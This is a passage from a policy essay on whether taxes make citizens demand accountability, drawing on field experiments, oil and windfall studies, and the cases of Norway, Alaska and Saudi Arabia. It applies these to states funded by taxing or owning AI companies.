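If taxes work by making people feel that public money belongs to them, a government or a campaign group might produce the same feeling about oil money. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Kampala with games in which 1,032 people played citizens. The leader again divided a fund, this time of 10 units, and each citizen named the smallest share they would accept without fining the leader.

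Taxing the citizens raised that share by 0.42 units compared with a windfall. Telling them that half of an oil fund "belongs to you, as the citizen" raised it by 0.44 units, and the same message about foreign aid raised it by 0.40. These people never held the money, but they became about as demanding as taxpayers. A vaguer message, that oil money is meant to belong to all Ugandans, had no effect, so people seem to need a definite share of their own before they demand more.

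The effect almost disappeared outside the laboratory. In a survey of 2,514 Ugandans, interviewers told some people how much their household would have received if the government had divided the country's oil or aid money equally, and asked them to plan how they would spend it. This made them feel considerably more ownership of the money. But they were no more likely, on average, to support an anti-corruption group, send a message to a national official or pay for information about public spending. The estimated effects on an index of these actions were 0.02 standard deviations for oil and 0.04 for aid.

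Among people who doubted they could influence the government, the exercise did seem to increase action, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This result deserves caution, because de la Cuesta and colleagues had predicted larger effects among people who felt more influential, and the estimates for that group were slightly negative. Learning how much money they never saw may have discouraged them.

Another set of experiments found that people demanded no more scrutiny of tax revenue than of oil or aid money. In *Taxation without representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017) asked Ghanaians and Ugandans to sign petitions and donate money to help scrutinize public spending. About half did so, regardless of where the public money came from. The result was the same among better-educated people, wealthier people and those who paid tax themselves. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue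 Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests two reasons: VAT hides what people pay, and people already feel strongly that all public revenue is theirs.

This null result deserves at least as much weight as the positive ones, because the samples were representative and the actions were real. It also doesn't contradict them, since players in the games had money taken from them a few minutes before they decided whom to punish, while survey respondents only heard a description of where the government gets its money. Together, the experiments suggest that losing money makes people more demanding, but that a reminder that taxes exist usually doesn't.

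### What mayors do with windfalls

Comparing towns within one country can help show whether officials behave differently, since the towns share the same laws and parties. In Brazil, the federal government pays each town a grant that jumps at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more than an almost identical town just below it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) compared such towns using reports from federal auditors, who choose which towns to audit by lottery. A grant 10 percent larger raised the chance that auditors found corruption by about 5 percentage points, and the chance that they found a serious case by about 7. With larger grants, mayors also faced less educated challengers and won reelection more often.

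Oil royalties seem to do little good in Brazil either. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found that towns with oil reported spending much more on public services, but household surveys and official records showed that services and living standards improved far less than that spending should have bought.

Neither study proves that the same mayors would have spent tax money better. More money of any kind may tempt officials, and it lets them steal some while still giving voters more than before. Two other studies do compare taxes with other revenue, and Sjursen calls them the exceptions in a literature that otherwise fails to separate cause from coincidence. Lucie Gadenne (2017) studied a program that helped Brazilian towns collect their own taxes. The towns that joined raised more revenue and used it for more and better school facilities, while extra federal grants produced no improvement.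 In Colombia, Luis Martínez (2023) compared property tax revenue, which rises when the authorities update land values, with oil royalties, which rise with the world price. An extra peso of tax improved local services much more than an extra peso of royalties.

These findings are the best evidence that the source of money affects how well a government spends it, but they don't establish that taxpayers' demands are the reason. Neither study measured what citizens demanded. A town that signs up for help with tax collection may have an unusually capable mayor, and better record-keeping in the tax office could improve the school budget too. Oil prices also rise and fall, so a careful mayor in Colombia might hesitate to hire teachers with money that could be gone in two years. This last explanation fits the Brazilian grants less well, because they depend on population and are steadier.

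Windfalls don't always replace taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them a share of natural resource revenue. Those districts spent more but didn't lower local taxes, so if paying tax had given residents a reason to complain, they still had it. But if wages shrank, a national government would lose wage taxpayers whether or not it found other revenue.

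The nearest equivalent from a rich country comes from Norway, where some municipalities earn large sums from hydropower. Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik (2015) found that municipalities with more revenue provided services less efficiently, but that this was no more true of hydropower revenue than of other revenue. Where courts, auditors and newspapers work well, the amount of revenue may matter more than its source.

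### Taxes that people hardly notice

In most of the experiments that found an effect, people knew exactly what they were paying. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, examined what happens when they don't. Players in Kampala earned a wage, bought a small item such as soap or rice, and then chose the smallest amount they would accept from a leader with a fund of 1,000 shillings. In one version, a 500-shilling VAT doubled the item's price, and the interviewer visibly moved that money into the leader's fund. In another, players paid the same tax but heard about it only briefly, during the group training.

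Compared with a windfall, the visible VAT raised the minimum that players would accept by about 56 shillings, and the hidden VAT raised it by 28. A direct tax had roughly the same effect as the visible VAT, so the effect depended on whether people saw the tax, not on what kind of tax it was. Only 30 percent of players with the hidden tax could say where the leader's fund came from, compared with 69 percent of those with the visible one.

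Ordinary VAT is probably even less noticeable, because people have had years to get used to it. In a national survey in 2011 and 2012, only 38.5 percent of Ugandans said they paid VAT, though almost everyone does.

Wage taxes are less visible than a tax bill but more visible than a VAT hidden in prices. De la Cuesta and colleagues expect income tax to stay fairly visible even when employers withhold it, because it appears on payslips and annual returns, but they think people often overlook payroll taxes. Martin's model supports a more pessimistic view. If workers think of their take-home pay as their income, they don't feel the tax as a loss, and public services look like a gain, just as they do in an oil state. Most Americans who file a tax return also get a refund, so filing, when they think most about income tax, may feel like receiving money from the government.

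Sjursen's experiment contains the only direct test of this among the studies discussed here. In one version, the players' work produced the fund but the money went straight to the leader, which Sjursen compares to withholding. People were hardly more willing to punish in this version than with a windfall, so Sjursen recommends collecting tax after people have been paid. But the estimate is too imprecise to support much policy, because its 95 percent confidence interval (−0.17 to +0.25 standard deviations) includes both no effect and the full effect of a visible tax on earnings.

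Other research in rich countries has found that people object less to taxes they don't notice. Amy Finkelstein (2009) found that American toll roads charged more once drivers could pay electronically, and that politicians became less reluctant to raise tolls in election years. Marika Cabral and Caroline Hoxby (2012) found higher property taxes and fewer tax revolts in areas where more homeowners paid the tax through their monthly mortgage bill. Harold Wilensky (2002) found fewer protests in OECD countries that relied more on indirect taxes such as VAT. However, later work by Lucy Martin and a colleague found that protesters were just as likely to target indirect taxes as direct ones.

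These studies mostly measure resistance to the tax itself. A driver who notices the toll may want a lower toll rather than a better highway department, and a voter who resents income tax may be content with a government that does less. The fiscal contract depends on people wanting something in return, and there is much less evidence about that from rich countries. British taxpayers now receive annual statements of how the government spends their money. Lucy Barnes and colleagues (2018) found that reading one improved people's knowledge of public spending but barely changed their attitudes to it.

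The laboratory results are still a reason for caution about replacing wage taxes with a consumption tax, which Korinek and Lockwood recommend as the first step. Voters would easily notice a new 37.5 percent tax, and would probably demand more of government for a while. The effect could fade within a few years if shops included the tax in their prices, as they do in Europe. American shops usually add sales tax at the register and print it on the receipt, and keeping that practice would cost a government almost nothing.

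## How far a state funded by AI capital would resemble an oil state

An oil state owns an asset that can't move, so it can raise money without anyone's agreement at home. A state funded by AI might depend much more on other people. It could tax a few AI companies, tax what people buy with state payments, or own shares in the companies.

| | Oil state | Taxes a few AI companies | Taxes people who live on transfers | Owns AI shares |
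|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Foreign buyers of oil | The companies' owners and customers | Whoever funds the transfers | The companies' customers |
| Can the payer leave? | The oil can't | The profits often can | Yes, and the budget would improve | The state's claim follows the profits |
| Do citizens see a tax? | No | Hardly | Yes, if receipts show it | No, but they may see a dividend |
| Who can withhold the money? | Oil workers, or buyers acting together | The companies | Whoever funds the transfers | Company boards and foreign governments |

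The state's need for people as workers, officials and soldiers depends on what AI can do, so it is the same for all three AI-funded states. Iranian oil workers could cut off the shah's income by going on strike, but a data center runs with a small staff. Chipmakers and power companies could do more to stop a data center than its staff could, though many of the chipmakers are abroad. Officials and soldiers would keep their leverage as long as the government needs humans in those jobs.

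### Companies that can take their profits elsewhere

Bates and Lien argue that a taxpayer's influence comes from what it could withhold. Suppose five AI companies each earn $200 billion in a country that taxes profits at 25 percent, and one of them can move 40 percent of its profit abroad. That company could withhold $20 billion of the $250 billion the five would owe in tax, which by Bates and Lien's logic would give it influence over the state.

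1. If it moves the profit, the government loses 25 percent of $80 billion, or $20 billion a year.
2. The government would therefore gain from any concession that keeps the profit in the country and costs less than $20 billion, such as looser regulation or a subsidized power line.
3. The company could also ask for a lower tax rate. At any rate above 15 percent, the government collects more from all of its profit than it would from the 60 percent that can't move.
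4. If all five companies can make the same threat, the rate for the whole industry could fall to about 15 percent, and revenue from $250 billion to $150 billion.

Citizens who pay no tax have nothing comparable to offer. They can still vote, and real governments want to be reelected as well as funded. But a government funded by AI capital would answer partly to a handful of companies, whereas a modern oil state can often ignore everyone. Ireland, which depends heavily on a few companies for revenue, spent eight years arguing in court that it shouldn't have to collect €13 billion from Apple.

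A state that taxes AI companies may have more in common with Iran in 1951 than with Saudi Arabia today. When Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry that year, the big Western companies boycotted Iranian oil and pumped more in neighboring countries, and Iran's oil income almost disappeared. Two years later, a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister.

The threat to leave is limited because AI companies need electricity, chips, courts and customers, and because the United States taxes part of the profit that American companies book abroad. If the companies compete closely, a rival may take over the customers of one that leaves, and the government can tax the rival. Each company would also have less leverage if there were more of them. If a thousand companies split the same $1,000 billion of profit equally, one company's threat to move 40 percent of its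 share would put only $100 million of tax revenue at risk. Competition policy would therefore affect how much influence any one taxpayer has over the government.

Dependence on companies can have some benefits for citizens. Investors want courts that can rule against the government, and other people can use the same courts. But AI companies would have less reason to care about schools or clinics if they employed few people.

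### A tax on money the state has just paid out

Suppose a woman receives $30,000 a year from the government, has no other income and spends it all. A consumption tax of 37.5 percent takes $8,182 and leaves her with $21,818 of goods. She and the government would be in the same position if it had sent her $21,818 and not taxed her. The tax on her spending raises no new money, so the funding has to come from someone else, probably the owners of AI companies.

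Dependence on transfers reverses the usual effect of a citizen's threat to leave. If a worker who pays $12,000 a year more in tax than she costs the state emigrates, the government loses that $12,000. If the woman living on transfers emigrates, it saves $21,818. She could withhold consumption tax by refusing to shop, but the government could recover the lost revenue by cutting her next payment.

The tax might still affect her politically, since players in the Kampala games became more demanding after losing money they had only just received. Residents of Kananga probably got their leverage from refusing to pay, but that wouldn't work for her, so she might feel like a taxpayer but lack a taxpayer's bargaining power.

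### The state as a shareholder

Public ownership comes closest to the modern oil state, because the government gets money without taxing citizens. It also reduces the companies' leverage. Dynan and colleagues observe that companies avoid tax to leave more for their shareholders, so a government that owns shares gets part of what they save. They also think ownership would last longer than a high tax rate, since a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax but would face greater political and legal obstacles to giving up the shares.

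A small ownership stake gives the state only modest protection against profit shifting. If a company earns $100 in profit, taxed at 25 percent, and the state owns 20 percent of the shares, the state collects $25 in tax and has a claim to $15 of what remains, $40 in all. If the company moves the profit to a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the state loses the tax and its claim rises to $19, so its total falls by more than half. The company's board can also reinvest the profit instead of paying it out to shareholders.

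A state that owns shares in foreign companies also depends on foreign governments, which can freeze those assets. The UN Security Council froze the assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

A government that owns AI companies profits from the industry it is supposed to regulate. If it owned half the industry, a safety rule that cost the companies $10 billion would cost the government $5 billion as a shareholder, before counting lost tax. If it passed its income on as dividends, voters would share its financial interest in avoiding such rules. Controlling stakes would create a further danger that oil doesn't, because the government could influence the AI systems that its critics, newspapers and courts use in their work.

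### What rich democracies already have

Rich democracies have competitive elections and independent courts, which most oil states of the 1970s lacked when the oil money arrived. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A country that taxes AI companies also differs from places like Kuwait in having private wealth outside the state. People who don't depend on the government for their money can pay for newspapers, lawsuits and opposition campaigns. They can also spend it to advance their own interests. In 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political organization with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation.

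Ordinary people also own some of the companies, mostly through pension funds and retirement accounts, and this ownership gives them legal rights that don't depend on government generosity. Most Americans get little protection from it, because the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the stock that households hold.

### Norway still lives mostly on taxes

Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969. Its sovereign wealth fund receives the state's net oil income and invests it abroad. Parliament budgets more spending than taxes from the rest of the economy will cover, and money from the fund closes the gap. Under a guideline, the government keeps the gap, adjusted for the business cycle, near the fund's expected return after inflation. It estimated that return at 4 percent until 2018 and has since used 3 percent.

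Norway's proposed budget for 2026 spends 2,165 billion kroner outside the oil sector, according to the government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Taxes from the mainland economy supply 72 percent of that, the oil fund 21 percent and other income 7 percent. The 21 percent understates the fund's usual share because of an unusual change in the timing of tax payments, and the government's adjusted figure is 26.8 percent.

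Norway's oil revenue and its fund's interest and dividends make up about 37 percent of the central government's income, close to the 40 percent at which Luciani would call a country an allocation state. But the government saves so much of this money that it still needs taxes to fund its spending. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can own enormous wealth, but weaker evidence that it can rely on that wealth to pay for government.

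Norway's reliance on its fund is growing, although the government has kept to the guideline. Between 2024 and 2026, the fund's adjusted share of spending rose from 21.5 to 26.8 percent, while yearly withdrawals stayed below 3 percent of the fund's value. Most of the fund's recent growth has come from investment returns. The government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner from the fund in 2027 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026), and a deal between the parties in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). Together, these amounts are about 2.7 percent of the fund, which is worth about 23 trillion kroner (Poslovni dnevnik, *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*).

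A rule based on the fund's value therefore limits how fast a country uses up its savings, but not how dependent it becomes on them. The IMF warned in 2025 that a large fall in the fund could force a sudden budget adjustment. If the fund lost 30 percent of its 2026 value, 3 percent of the remainder would be about 149 billion kroner less than the planned spending from the fund. Mainland taxes would have to rise by almost a tenth to replace that money. The guideline allows several years for such an adjustment. Hansjörg Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, describes a debate about adding a limit on spending itself.

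Norway's oil fund is already invested in AI, and Nvidia and Microsoft have been among its largest holdings. In November 2025, the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to sell big American technology companies. Parliament made the decision openly, but it shows how owning shares in a company can make a government reluctant to act against that company.

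### Alaska's argument over the dividend

Alaska kept less of its tax system than Norway did. It abolished its income tax in 1980, three years after oil began to flow through its pipeline. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* values the fund at $89.3 billion in April 2026. The yearly withdrawal from the fund provides more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue.

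Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal, but legislators can spend its accumulated earnings by simple majority. A formula from the 1980s would have set the 2026 dividend at about $3,800, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska governor debuts fiscal plan, including statewide sales tax and guaranteed PFD* (2026). Legislators haven't followed the formula since 2015. They can override it because each year's budget is also a law, and the newer law prevails when two conflict. Nearly 600,000 residents were due dividends of $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

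Withholding $2,600 per person from the dividend leaves roughly $1.6 billion for public services. This works like a $2,600 tax on every recipient, rich or poor, including children, so a family of four loses $10,400. An income tax could raise the same amount mostly from people with higher incomes. Keithley (2026), an advocate for the dividend, makes this argument in *Who pays for increased school spending* and estimates that paying for $342.6 million of school funding through dividend cuts would cost a family of four $2,200.

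Services have suffered too. Economists at the University of Alaska's ISER (2026) calculate that the state cut dividends by $1 billion and operating spending from its general revenue by $1.6 billion between 2016 and 2026, after inflation. The state drew down its savings between 2015 and 2020 (Alper, *Taxation in Alaska*, 2025). Oil still makes school funding uncertain. In 2026, districts had to wait until August 31 to learn how much one-time money they would get from an oil surplus (Stone, *Alaska school districts plead for guidance on oil surplus funding*, 2026).

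Alaskans still watch public money closely. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016 and abandoned his reelection campaign two years later. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, won after promising larger dividends, then faced a recall campaign when he cut services. Voters are this vigilant without paying state income tax, which counts against the strict form of the fiscal contract. Their vigilance fits the Kampala finding that people become more demanding when someone tells them that a definite share of the money is theirs.

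However, they defend the payment most effectively, and it competes with everything else the state does. Walker, running again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a final $10,000 payment, according to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. Alaska is also an imperfect test of what would happen to an independent country, because its residents pay federal income tax and federal courts would protect their voting rights if the state tried to take them away.

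### Saudi Arabia's VAT

Saudi Arabia turned to consumption taxes when oil prices fell. It introduced a 5 percent VAT in January 2018, after several years of low prices, and tripled the rate in July 2020, after prices had fallen again. Before 2018, most citizens had paid almost no tax. By 2023, taxes on goods and services supplied around a fifth of government revenue.

When Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax (VAT), people complained about the cost of living. Within days, the king responded by ordering an extra 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month for state employees for a year, and the government agreed to pay citizens' VAT on private schooling and health care. In 2020, the government withdrew the allowance just before raising the tax. No large public movement for an elected parliament followed either the tax's introduction or its increase, and the country still has no elected national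 legislature.

The public's silence is hard to interpret because Saudi Arabia imprisons its critics, so some Saudis may have wanted a say but been afraid to ask. The tax was also included in shop prices, where the evidence suggests people notice it less, and social reforms such as letting women drive may have earned the government some goodwill. Still, the case shows that a broad tax isn't enough to produce representation within a few years.

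Kuwait makes the link between taxation and representation look weaker still. Its citizens pay neither income tax nor VAT, yet for decades they had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf, until the emir suspended it in 2024. Saudi Arabia turned to taxes because oil revenue was unreliable, and a state that could count on growing AI income would have less reason to introduce them.

### Designs for keeping citizens in control

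An equal dividend, the design in the Sanders bill, protects against favoritism, but a majority can easily cut it, as Alaska's legislators showed. Inflation can also erode it. In 2010 Iran's government began paying almost everyone about $45 a month to make up for higher fuel and food prices, but it let inflation erase most of the payment's value by the end of the decade.

Constitutional protection would make the dividend harder to cut. In January 2026, Dunleavy proposed an amendment that would reserve half of the fund's yearly withdrawal, about $2 billion, for dividends. This is about $1.3 billion more than the state set aside for the 2026 payments, so the state would have to cut services or impose new taxes to cover the difference. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, also wants to amend the constitution's provision on the fund. *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley 2026) objects that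 protecting the fund as a single account would secure the government's revenue but leave families exposed unless the amendment also protected the dividend.

If individuals owned the accounts, legislators could not take the shares through an ordinary budget vote. Trammell and Patel, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, think only redistributing capital itself would keep "real power" widely distributed once people lose their economic power. But people might sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, and many soon sold them cheaply to buyers who accumulated large stakes in state companies.

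Dynan and colleagues describe two ways to set up the accounts. People could receive claims on a public fund that they can't sell or borrow against and must convert into a lifetime income in old age. This prevents a sell-off, but the government still chooses the investments, and people may not feel they own an asset they can't control. Alternatively, young adults could receive index fund shares that they could sell, perhaps with a penalty for selling early. This would give them real control, including the freedom to make bad decisions.

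The United States has begun something like the second version. The Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025 give $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 through 2028, invested in American shares. If the money earned 5 percent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, and a 5 percent payout would then be $120 a year. Paying $12,000 a year at that rate would require $240,000 in the account. Garman's *Citizens' Equity* (2026), another proposal that Dynan and colleagues discuss, would collect contributions from all companies, which avoids the need to define an AI company.

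Spending rules protect future citizens by limiting what a government can withdraw from the fund now. Alaska caps its withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, so a 30 percent fall in the fund's value lasting one year would reduce the withdrawal by only 6 percent. But legislators can change a rule set by ordinary law, and Norway's experience shows that a government can come to rely more on its fund without breaking the rules. The Sanders bill's required payout guarantees people some money but could drain the fund if returns were poor. Dynan and colleagues warn that budget forecasts could count the high expected returns on shares without allowing for the risk, and so encourage a government to spend money it may never receive.

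An independent board is meant to stop politicians from using the fund to help allies or punish critics. In Malaysia, where the prime minister chaired the advisory board of the state fund 1MDB, people connected to it stole several billion dollars. Formal independence may not be enough. In 2021, the governor-appointed trustees of Alaska's fund dismissed its chief executive after she argued against withdrawals above the limit. Legislators hired investigators to find out why.

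Norway also leaves less to fight over by restricting what its fund can own. The fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10 percent of a listed company's voting shares. These limits suit the passive investment fund that Dynan and colleagues discuss, but they conflict with proposals for an equity tax that would give the public a voice inside AI companies. A board that held half the shares of every large AI company would be so powerful that holding it accountable would become a problem. Spreading the votes among individual account holders might help, though most small shareholders don't vote.

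A visible tax on everyone helps keep the public interested in how the government spends its money. Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax would do this if receipts showed it. The tax would give little bargaining power to people whose only income comes from the state, but it could still remind them to pay attention to government spending. Anyone with earnings or assets would be contributing money of their own. Dynan and colleagues mention that eliminating payroll taxes would make employing people roughly 15 percent cheaper, but would also weaken the idea that workers have earned their pensions.

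Alaska's history is a reason to lower such taxes rather than abolish them. In 2015, facing an expected shortfall of $3.5 billion, Walker proposed restoring the income tax (Fortune, *This State is Considering Its First Income Tax in 35 Years*, 2015), but the legislature refused. Dunleavy's 2026 plan included a temporary sales tax that would peak at 4 percent in summer, when many buyers are tourists. Keithley's *Does “Pro-Math” mean “Pro-Wealthy”?* (2026) quotes a 2020 interview in which Kreiss-Tomkins called some kind of broad tax "basically inevitable". A government that keeps a low income tax can raise the rate when its investments return less than expected, but Alaska would first have to persuade residents to accept a tax they haven't paid for 46 years.
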